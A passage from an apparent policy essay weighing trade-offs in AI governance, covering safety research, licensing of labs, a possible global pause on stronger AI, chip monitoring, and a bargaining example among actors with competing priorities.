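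Their claim is convincing if it means that some measures would advance one of these values without setting back the others. Using existing models to tutor students or search for medicines brings benefits without requiring stronger AI. Public money for safety research can reduce the danger without delaying anyone's treatment, provided the research doesn't take chips away from hospitals. Some tools make it easier for citizens to follow and join a public debate. Independent tests of new models can give both regulators and voters better information, and they need not take long.

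But governments can't maximize all three. Bengio and Privitera acknowledge that publishing a model's code spreads power but may also help someone engineer a virus. They would give the public a say in overseeing dangerous technology without giving everyone access to it. This is sensible, but people who want to run the models themselves would still lose something.

Their licensing proposal involves a similar trade-off. Allowing only certified labs to train the next generation of general-purpose models might keep out careless developers, but it would also protect existing licence holders. Participation also takes time. One expert in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues observed that democratic decisions are slow because every group in society needs a hearing. Patients waiting for a new drug may object to that delay.

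The hardest conflict is over stronger AI. Bengio and Privitera say a temporary global pause on some kinds of development might become necessary. During such a pause, a patient whose cure depended on a stronger model would have to wait, whatever other measures the actors agreed on.

Adopting the easy measures first can make the hard bargain more difficult. In the four-option example, if the default is accelerate, all four actors would accept the improved version, which has less risk and more widely spread power. But the early-benefits actor values this version at 69 points, so the others would have to offer him at least 14 points to accept regulation with defensive spending instead, up from 3 before the improvements. The catastrophe actor might want to block the improvements to keep her bargaining position, but then everyone would face the higher risk until the talks ended.

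Chip monitoring is an exception. It would make a later pause easier to enforce, so people who oppose any pause may object to it.
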